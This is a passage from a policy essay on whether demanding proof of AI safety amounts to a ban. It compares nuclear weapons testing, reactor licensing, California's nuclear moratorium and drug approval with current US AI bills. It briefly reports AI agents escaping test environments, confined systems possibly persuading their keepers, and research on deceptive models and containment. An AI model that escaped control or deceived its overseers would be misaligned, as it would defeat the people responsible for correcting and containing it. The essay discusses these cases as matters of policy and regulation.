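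If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was lenient. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people born later. Kent compared catastrophe risks with regulators' limits on radiation and concluded that, to be consistent, the risk should be no more than about 1 in 10^15 per year. By that standard, Compton's limit was billions of times too high. Compton might have answered that the alternative was a German bomb, which he and Oppenheimer feared when they decided to press ahead while the calculations continued. AI companies similarly cite their rivals as a reason not to wait.

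The people building the bomb were also the ones who judged the proof that it would not ignite the atmosphere sufficient. Teller raised the danger, helped analyze it and signed the report. No outsider could check the work, because the project was secret, and nobody asked the public what risk it would accept. Bethe recalled that Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, to relieve the tension before the test. Kent advises agreeing on acceptable limits of risk well before a hazardous experiment, and including experts who have no stake in it.

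The physicists were right about the air. But Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the same group also thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and igniting it proved to be very difficult.

A more serious error came on March 1, 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that the lithium-6 in the fuel would feed the reaction and that the more common lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons caused lithium-7 to feed it too. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died within months.

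Bravo exceeded its predicted yield by a factor of 2.5, and an error that large in the energy balance would have more than used up the 1.6 margin in LA-602. The conclusion about the atmosphere would still have held, because the physicists had deliberately overstated the reactions and no bomb could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. Bravo's designers used their best estimate, with no such allowance for error, and it omitted a reaction they had dismissed. A safety case that uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions is therefore worth much more than one that uses best estimates, even when the people preparing them are equally skilled.

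The accident also complicates Tegmark's claim that with hydrogen bombs one mistake was one too many. The United States made a large mistake with one, and people learned from it. Public anger over the fallout helped to bring about the 1963 treaty under which member states stopped testing in the atmosphere. But nobody could have learned from a full nuclear war or a burning atmosphere. Only some nuclear accidents cross Tegmark's threshold, and the same may be true of accidents with advanced AI.

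### How the United States licenses reactors

Tegmark's best example of premarket proof is the nuclear reactor. He told Ball that the law requires a company to show by calculation, before building, that the risk of a meltdown is below "one in 10,000 years", and lets the company choose any design that meets that limit. Wasil and colleagues rely on the same figure.

The figure is real, but it isn't in the law. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the NRC's regulations make a construction permit depend on "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without undue risk, but neither standard is defined by a number. Applicants have mostly satisfied the commission by showing that a design can withstand a specified set of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, with backup systems in case something fails. This kind of evidence resembles the checkable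 statements about turbine blades that Ball described in aviation.

The numbers come from the NRC's 1986 policy statement on safety goals. For somebody living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents, and the risk of dying from cancer caused by the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. These goals guide the regulator's own rules, and a plant doesn't lose its license for missing them. In 1990 the commission accepted a simpler additional benchmark, that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Companies that seek approval for a new standard design must now submit a probabilistic risk assessment, and NRC staff compare its results with the benchmark. Tegmark's description fits this procedure fairly well,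 but most American reactors got their construction permits before the procedure existed.

Ball replied that Tegmark was right in principle but that things are much more complicated in practice. Regulators also issue guidelines, which push companies toward some technologies and away from others. A company with an unusual reactor can't get a permit just by presenting its calculation, because the regulator's staff developed their methods and expectations around the reactors they already know.

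The order of events also supports Ball's argument. The first large American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, and the government published its first full estimate of accident probabilities in 1975. Engineers learned to calculate the risk of a meltdown partly by running reactors and recording which pumps and valves failed. If regulators had required that calculation first, they might have waited a very long time.

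Nuclear regulators could learn from accidents because a country usually survives a meltdown. The benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 years applies to each reactor, so with about 95 reactors, the chance of at least one damaged core in the United States over 40 years is around 31 percent. The NRC can accept that because a damaged core need not release much radiation, as Three Mile Island showed in 1979. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the benchmark, and regulators know this only because they had accidents to count.

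Nobody could use accidents to check whether a permanent loss of control of AI is rarer than once in 10,000 years. Reactor licensing is a good guide for AI harms that people can survive and study, such as criminals using AI to break into computers. For the harms that motivate the irreversibility reply, it offers a way to organize evidence and assign the burden of proof, but there would be no accident record to make its numbers believable.

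### California's fifty-year condition

In 1976 California adopted a rule much closer to the demand the ban charge describes. Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) recounts that the legislature amended the act that had created the state's energy commission to bar new nuclear plants until certain conditions were met. The main condition concerns high-level waste, chiefly spent fuel, which remains dangerous for many thousands of years. LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* reproduces the text, which requires the commission to find that a demonstrated means of disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission must then report to the legislature, which can reject the finding. The law exempted four reactors, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

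Only the federal government can meet this condition, however safe a power company's reactor is, and it has tried and failed. Congress promised in 1982 that it would begin taking utilities' spent fuel by 1998, and later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent repository. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. Finland has built a deep repository for its own spent fuel, so the obstacle in the United States seems to be at least as much political as technical. California's law applies the same condition whether the obstacle is political or technical.

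Two utilities sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, but on a narrow ground. Congress had reserved the regulation of radiation hazards to the federal government, and Justice Byron White wrote that a state could not halt nuclear construction over safety concerns. America's best-known "until proven" rule for nuclear power survived because the Court accepted California's explanation that the law's purpose was economic rather than safety-related. Without a place to send spent fuel, a plant might fill its storage pools and have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for a reactor that produced no electricity.

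Half a century later, the condition is still unmet. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that spent fuel sits at the power plants. San Onofre closed in 2013 over the cost of replacing its steam generators. Diablo Canyon, now the state's only nuclear plant, produced more than 8 percent of the electricity generated in California last year, and the state has extended its life through 2030.

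In August 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2647, which orders a study of new reactors. *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026) announced on September 30 that Gavin Newsom had signed it. The study will consider whether new plants could help the state reach 100 percent carbon-free electricity by 2045. The law leaves the 1976 condition in force.

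Nobody has offered the demonstration California asked for. Penn reports that lawmakers are much less worried about waste than they used to be and more worried about their climate goals. The bill's sponsor, Lisa Calderon, said that California had made its choice "based on the technologies and needs of that era". Ball warned of this problem, that a regulatory regime would write one period's assumptions into law. The 1976 law had no expiry date and did not require anyone to review every few years whether the condition still made sense.

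But fifty years without new plants does not by itself show that the rule was wrong. The legislators set a specific condition, and the federal government has failed to meet it. If nuclear waste could have ended civilization, fifty years of waiting would have been easily justified. The case against the law is that spent fuel in guarded casks is a local and manageable hazard, while electricity from fossil fuels was doing harm the whole time.

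### What the restrictions cost

The harm from doing without nuclear power is easy to overlook because it consists mostly of extra deaths from air pollution. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear plants prevented about 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity, which is plausible for most of that period.

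Plant closures give more direct evidence. *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure* (Davis and Hausman, 2016) found that when San Onofre stopped generating in 2012, gas plants replaced most of its output. In the first year, carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 9 million tonnes and the cost of generating electricity rose by about $350 million. When Germany phased out reactors after the Fukushima accident, coal replaced much of their output. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2019 working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimated that this caused around 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

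Japan stopped all its reactors after Fukushima, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that people used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. By their estimate, this precaution caused more deaths than the accident itself. Officials can expect a public inquiry if a reactor they approved melts down, but not if elderly people die after turning down their heating.

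These studies measure what happened when reactors closed. They don't show that California's law, or regulation in general, kept new reactors from opening, and researchers disagree about that. The 1976 law probably stopped some construction. San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after failing to get an exemption. But utilities across the country eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, including those in states with no such law, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast and interest rates climbed.

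Those who blame regulation point out that the NRC changed its requirements while plants were under construction, especially after Three Mile Island, which forced builders to redo finished work. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of those expenses came from safety rules and some from poor management. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell over time in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, so a requirement to prove safety evidently doesn't have to make an industry unaffordable.

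The absence of a moratorium does not guarantee that anyone will build reactors. Georgia has no moratorium, and the two reactors completed there in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Opponents of new plants in California argue that solar, wind and batteries are cheaper and quicker to install. According to Penn, solar, wind, hydropower and geothermal plants generated 70 percent of the electricity produced in the state last year, up from about 49 percent in 2020. California's 1976 law probably did the most harm in the decades when the alternative to a reactor was burning gas, and that harm has shrunk as better substitutes have arrived.

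### Which precedent fits which proposal

Like the nuclear weapons treaties, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues and the upper tier of Miotti's plan would forbid an activity to nearly everyone and depend on monitoring a scarce material. Supporters of these plans should defend them as bans, just as the governments that wrote the NPT defended that treaty. They should also explain why giving up the benefits of AI is worth it, which those governments never had to do for the bomb.

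Affirmative safety resembles reactor licensing, in which some applicants can expect to succeed. The resemblance is closest for current models under supervision, whose failures people can count, and much weaker for superintelligence.

Requiring a safety case before training resembles the check on whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, since both require developers to reason about something that doesn't exist yet. Such a case can succeed if researchers understand how the disaster would happen and can assume the worst at each step. But Los Alamos is a poor precedent for who should judge the case. An AI company that decides in private that its next model is safe enough to train is doing what Compton did, usually with less science to rely on.

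The Statement on Superintelligence is most like California's law. A developer can't deliver broad scientific consensus or public buy-in any more than a power company can open a federal waste repository, and the Statement sets no date for reviewing either condition. This should worry its supporters as well as its critics. California may end its moratorium before the waste problem is solved, because voters and legislators now want the electricity. People could likewise drop a prohibition on superintelligence before its conditions are met if they want the technology badly enough.

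## Whether the reply concedes the ban charge or rebuts it

While a prohibition is in force, its effects don't show whether it will ever end. California's rule on nuclear plants is conditional, but for fifty years it has affected utilities much as a ban would. The irreversibility reply answers only some of what critics may mean when they say that requiring proof of AI safety amounts to a ban. They may mean that the requirement would stop development now, that it would stop it forever, or that stopping would be a mistake.

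### What the ban charge claims

The ban charge usually combines four claims. The first is that no developer can pass the test today, so development would stop. The second is that no developer could ever pass it. Some critics add that supporters secretly want a ban and call it a safety standard to make it sound reasonable. Nearly all critics also assume that a halt would be bad, since otherwise they would not object to one.

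The reply concedes that requiring proof of safety would in effect be a ban. In his opening statement in the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark said most scientists in the field agree that "we have no clue at the moment" how to control something vastly smarter than people. He offered this as a reason for the rule. A supporter has no need to deny this ignorance, because it keeps developers from passing the test and is also part of what makes the system dangerous.

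How much a defender gives up by conceding the ban charge depends on which systems the rule covers. Someone who wants proof only for superintelligence concedes a halt to something nobody sells yet. With a threshold like the 10^24 operations in Miotti's 2023 plan, the concession would cover every leading AI company's main products.

The reply assumes that the ban would not be permanent, since it makes sense to wait only for something that can happen, but it does not argue for this. Its premises about irreversible harm and unequal losses concern what happens if a system is unsafe, and they give no reason to think that researchers will learn how to make one safe.

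In the earlier example comparing waiting with building, building at once had a positive value, and a wait that was certain to settle the question was worth more. Never building is worth nothing, so a temporary halt is better than building at once, but a permanent halt is worse. In that example, this is true for any risk between about 0.1 and 1 percent. Below that range people should build at once, and above it they should refuse even if they have to refuse forever. A critic who proved that nobody will ever pass the test would therefore defeat the reply for risks in the middle range. For higher risks the rule would survive, but its supporters would have to defend it as a permanent ban.

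The suspicion about hidden motives matters little. Sanders is open about his aim, since Axios describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The private hopes of other supporters do not make their argument any better or worse.

The reply concedes that requiring proof of safety would act as a ban, but disputes that this is a reason to reject the requirement. Its premises are meant to show that when a system could do irreversible harm, a halt is better than going ahead. The main disagreement is therefore about value, which the word "ban" obscures because people use it both to describe a rule and to condemn it.

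### Denying the label or accepting it

Many supporters would not concede even the prediction. They say that asking developers to show beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe is different from forbidding development. Tegmark's "Come back when you can" reflects this view, since the company may try again. He compared the procedure to drug approval, in which a company runs clinical trials, measures the benefits and side effects, and gives the results to experts with no money at stake. He imagined an antibiotic that works well against bronchitis but contains lead. The company has trouble showing that the lead is safe, so it tries the medicine without the lead.

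That refusal is useful because the company knows which ingredient to remove. An AI developer whose model fails a test of control may not know which part of the training caused the failure. The developer could still reapply, but it would know much less about what to change beforehand.

Critics answer the denial by arguing that a demand for proof makes sense when people already know that some designs are safe and the maker has to show that it used one of them. They say nobody has that knowledge about advanced AI, so enforcing the demand as written would stop all development. If officials enforce it loosely, they will accept whatever developers can produce, which may have little to do with safety. It might be a document thousands of pages long that only a large company can afford to write, or proof that a model never prints a racial slur.

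The dilemma leaves out a middle option. Applicants for US reactor licenses show that a design can withstand a specified set of accidents. This doesn't prove that the reactor will never melt down, but it is still highly relevant to safety. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to show that their tools can pick out the deceptive models in a mixed set, as Wasil and colleagues propose. But passing such a test would not show that a superintelligence was safe, and the critics are right that nobody can yet write a list of tests for such systems that is both achievable and sufficient.

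Another way to deny the "ban" label is to distinguish AI in general from a particular product. A pause requires someone to show that AI can be safe at all, the argument goes, whereas an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would require each developer to show only that its own system is safe. People who draw this distinction often argue for targeted rules instead of a general pause. Their opponents reply that any workable pause would let a developer go ahead after showing that its own system was safe. If so, "forbidden until the agency approves it" and "banned, with exceptions for what the agency approves" permit the same systems, and the dispute is mostly about words.

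The wording does matter when the agency fails to act. Before 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without first showing the government that it was safe. Congress's 1938 law made them submit evidence, but they could start selling if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. The 1962 law kept the applications and expert review but made companies wait for approval, so a medicine stays off the market if the FDA does not act. The irreversibility defense requires the 1962 version, because the reply is that an AI system should stay off the market while its safety is unsettled.

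Some opponents of a pause would accept rules against foreseeable harms once people understand the technology better. They then have to decide how much warning makes a harm foreseeable. One case of a model evading its developer's control before being shut down would seem to make loss of control foreseeable, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments more than once in 2026. But those agents were far from able to resist shutdown, so an opponent could still say that loss of control is not yet foreseeable.

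Other supporters accept the word "ban" and defend it. Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that "governments need to act now to prohibit superintelligence" instead of waiting for another warning shot. Sanders compares the situation to racing toward a cliff, where easing up on the gas is not enough (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). In September, more than 70 British lawmakers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a superintelligence ban proposed by Alex Sobel, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

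Supporters who concede that the requirement is a ban no longer have to show that anyone could meet it. But they have to defend the harder claim that avoiding irreversible harm is worth permanently giving up all the benefits of superintelligence, rather than only the part lost to a delay.

Some supporters of the Sanders bill give reasons that don't justify a permanent ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". That is a good reason to refuse a gamble at today's odds, but it would be weaker if researchers greatly improved the odds. Both men's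 reasons support the irreversibility reply at least as well as they support the bill.

A third group thinks the reply changes the subject. These critics objected that nobody can meet the standard. When a supporter answers by describing extinction, that answer would justify an open ban just as well, and it doesn't show that the standard is genuine. Ball noticed a shift in the opposite direction, from the prohibition he had come to argue against to a "licensing regime".

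Tegmark did move between the two positions. He opened by saying that anyone who rejects the Statement must think companies should be free to build superintelligence with no consensus that people can control it. That treats the Statement and no rules at all as the only options. Someone could reject the Statement and still support licensing under a more lenient standard, or rules for specific dangers, as Ball does. A supporter who compares AI with both drugs and hydrogen bombs should also say which rule each comparison supports. But supporters can fairly argue that a halt would be good, because the critics' charge assumes that it would be bad.

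### Four tests for a conditional prohibition

A rule's wording often shows whether its authors meant it to end. Four tests help to distinguish a conditional prohibition from a ban:

1. The rule states what would end the prohibition.
2. Somebody could meet that criterion, if not now then after research that people can describe.
3. The law permits the research that could produce the evidence.
4. Some official body has to decide when an applicant presents the evidence.

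A stated criterion gives a rejected applicant something to work toward. "Safe" is too vague to do this, while a risk below 1 in 100,000 is clear even if nobody can measure it yet. This test conflicts somewhat with the next, because it may be impossible to prove that a developer has met a precise limit, but officials can declare at any time that it has met a vague one.

It is often impossible to know in advance whether anyone could meet the criterion. A more practical test is whether anyone can describe a way to meet it, and whether the people under the prohibition can do what it requires. California's utilities can't, because only the federal government can open a repository for their nuclear waste.

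The test about research matters most when the prohibited thing does not exist yet. The US policy on mirror life fails this test because nobody can get federal funding to make a mirror organism. A rule like this can be sensible, but the evidence probably won't improve much while it is in force.

An agency with no duty to decide can turn a conditional prohibition into a ban by never acting on an application. US law gives the FDA 180 days to act on a new drug application, unless it and the applicant agree on a longer period. The agency may still refuse, and under the irreversibility reply an AI regulator would refuse whenever the evidence was inconclusive. But a duty to decide means that the applicant gets an answer, preferably with reasons. The 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research had no such procedure for most projects, so no scientist could have ended it by presenting evidence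 of safety.

The fourth test's distinction between a conditional prohibition and a ban holds even though a legislature can repeal any law, including a "permanent" ban. Under a conditional prohibition, the agency must approve a release if the evidence is good enough, whereas legislators can ignore the same evidence and keep a ban in place.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, opposes the bill partly for this reason in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He could accept a pause of several years but not a permanent ban that only an act of Congress could undo. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let companies develop systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy "only if and when" they showed a capable independent authority, with high assurance,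 that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes that this sets a high standard and gives companies an incentive to meet it, which a permanent ban does not. The strength of that incentive depends on whether investors believe that anyone can meet the standard.

These tests don't measure whether a rule is wise. A rule could pass all four and still halt development for twenty years, so passing them answers the claim about permanence but not the claim about effect. Failing all four doesn't make a rule wrong either, since few people would want a ban on private hydrogen bombs to include a procedure for approving them.

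### If researchers have to build a system to learn whether it is safe

Ball objects that researchers must build superintelligence to judge its safety. If he is right, a prohibition on development cannot pass the third test. When GPT-5 was OpenAI's current model, he thought regulators would allow GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was too frightening, which would end ordinary research on whether GPT-7 was safe.

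The objection makes two claims. The first, which hardly anyone on either side denies, is that safety researchers need real systems to study. The second, stronger claim is that they need the very system whose safety is in doubt. Engineers in other fields can often test a scale model instead, because they have theories of how a small bridge or wing differs from a large one. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so Ball reasonably doubts that experiments on weak systems can settle whether strong ones are safe.

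One reply is that a regulator could give permission in stages. Drug regulation works this way, so Tegmark's comparison partly answers Ball. The law lets a company test an unapproved drug on people to find out whether the FDA should approve it. The trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers, then expand to several hundred patients and later to a thousand or more, and the FDA can halt them at any stage. An AI regulator could similarly approve one increase in capability, examine the results and then decide about the next.

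The analogy to drug trials fails in an important way, though, because a drug that goes wrong in its first trial harms at most the volunteers who took it, and they had agreed to the risk. The first run of an AI system that can escape and spread puts everyone at risk, including people who have never heard of the experiment.

How much staging helps also depends on how well the evidence from each stage predicts what happens at the next. Suppose a developer takes ten steps toward superintelligence. At each step, there is a 1 percent chance that the evidence from the previous stage is badly misleading and, if it is, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so the total risk is about 1 percent. Now suppose the regulator insists on twenty steps, each half as large. If the chance of being misled at each step also halves, the total risk is still about 1 percent. If that chance falls to a quarter of its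 original value, the total risk drops to about 0.5 percent.

Smaller steps therefore reduce the risk only if the errors shrink faster than the steps do. A regulator could check for this by requiring developers to predict, before each training run, what the new model will be able to do and how it is likely to misbehave. If the predictions didn't improve as the steps got smaller, the regulator would know that staging was not working.

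Another reply is to let researchers build the system in a closed facility, supervised by outsiders who can stop the experiment and who gain nothing from releasing the result. This would work even if the bold claim is true. The developer would first have to show that the facility could contain the system, which is a narrower claim than that the system is safe and probably easier to support. Outside engineers could test the facility by trying to break out of it, and the developer could remove its network connections.

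The escapes of 2026 show that developers had not been containing their models well enough, and those models were much less capable than the ones a supervised research facility would have to hold. A confined system might still persuade one of its keepers to help it, and a thief might still steal its weights. Supervised research therefore requires proof of containment instead of proof of safety, and this could be nearly as hard to provide for a system far more capable than its keepers.

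Ball fears that exempting approved researchers would create a monopoly. That is a strong objection to plans that would put all their research in a single international project, like Miotti's and the one Scher and colleagues describe. It is a weaker objection to supervision in general, because inspectors can supervise several competing laboratories, just as American universities run separately licensed research reactors. But each additional laboratory is another place from which a dangerous system could escape, so a regulator would have to weigh the danger of concentrated power against a greater chance of accidents.

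Suppose neither reply works, and the only way to learn whether the full system is safe is to build it without reliable containment. Ball would then be right that a demand for proof is a ban on that system. But he would also have shown that whoever builds it first has no good evidence about what will happen, and if it goes wrong, nobody may be able to repair the damage. His case for building would then depend more heavily on his estimate that the risk of catastrophe is only about 0.01 percent, and he would have no experiment to support that estimate.

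### How the current proposals fare

None of the American proposals was law by early December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on December 4, notes that no federal law requires companies to evaluate a model's risks before release. The organization behind the Statement now wants both kinds of rule, since its proposal would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed such systems and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

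Two relevant bills were before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which they developed from their June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. Altman and Brockman's call for limits on superintelligence is a proposal rather than a bill.

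The Sanders and Casar bill needs two rows in the table because it treats superintelligence and other advanced AI differently.

| Proposal | What would end the prohibition | Could anyone meet it? | Lawful research | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in, neither defined | Perhaps, but no developer alone | Unclear, since it forbids development | Nobody named |
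| Sanders and Casar, on superintelligence | Nothing | No | Only on systems with no listed warning sign | Only Congress, which has no duty to act |
| Sanders and Casar, on other advanced AI | Rules that a new department would write | Depends on the rules | Below 10^25 operations during the pause | The new department |
| FRONTIER Act | No general prohibition; the June draft defines acceptable risk mitigation | Probably, for current models | Yes, with outside evaluation | Licensed evaluators assess the risk |
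| Anthropic's draft | No prohibition unless the government proves an imminent catastrophe | Seldom, and the government has to meet it | Yes | A federal court |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Adequate safeguards at each limit, not defined | Unknown | Yes, up to the current limit | Nobody named |

The superintelligence provision of the Sanders and Casar bill is a ban by every test, and its sponsors intend it as one. They compare its maximum sentence, 20 years in prison, to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their plan for other advanced AI is closer to a conditional prohibition. By Stan's account, work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once, and the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’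 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

The length of the pause depends on hiring and rule-writing, so no developer could shorten it with evidence of safety. A future government could end it quickly by issuing lenient rules, or keep it going for years by leaving the department short of staff. The 2014 funding pause had the same weakness, but this one carries prison sentences.

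The two parts of the bill are also hard to keep separate. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it can match people across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Stan describes the bill's text as requiring the system to beat people at most tasks. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the legislation, and Axios reports that Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the summary's wording, a model already on sale might fall under the permanent ban.

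The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that one is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If the sponsors are right, the department could never charter today's models, and the conditional part of the bill would apply only to weaker systems.

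This causes a problem for safety research. According to Roll Call, the listed traits include the ability to deceive humans. The test that Wasil and colleagues propose requires somebody to make deceptive models first, and the bill, read literally, would make that a crime. The department's duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities might leave some room for such work, but a cautious laboratory would want a clear exemption. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so researchers could be prosecuted even if producing a forbidden trait was not the purpose of their experiment.

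Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. In an interview that Reason links to, he said that this could not go on unabated "until we have better control on the situation". The wording is conditional, and it concerns the activity most closely connected with losing control. But no one could meet the condition until "better control" was defined, and recursive self-improvement would need a definition too. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that the company's use of AI in its research explained most of the acceleration. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide how much of companies' existing daily work counts as self-improvement.

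Altman and Brockman's limits have the right form for permission in stages, but like the Statement, they don't define the criterion or say who decides. Yet few people would call their proposal a ban, presumably because people expect OpenAI to keep building under it. Whether people call a rule a ban seems to depend at least as much on how strictly they expect it to be enforced as on how it is written.

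The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on outside evaluators but differ on who sets the standard. The *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the June draft defines, so developers would have a criterion to work toward. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Anthropic's draft would also never let the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and containment failures.

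Anthropic's draft reverses the burden of proof that the irreversibility reply calls for. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. In terms of the threshold formula, the judge would have to count the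 benefit B, but would have to count the loss L only when deciding whether the danger was large enough for the case to go ahead.

After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Critics call the strictest demands for proof of safety a ban because no developer can meet them. By the same reasoning, the draft as it stands is close to a general permission, because it lets the government act only on proof of imminent catastrophe, which the government could rarely provide in time.

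The Hugging Face attack in July shows how the draft might work. It caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department could have taken Amodei's forecast of a far more destructive swarm to court, but his warning would probably not have been enough to stop anything under his own company's draft, because a judge might well have ruled that a danger 6 to 12 months away, from models nobody had finished building, was not imminent.
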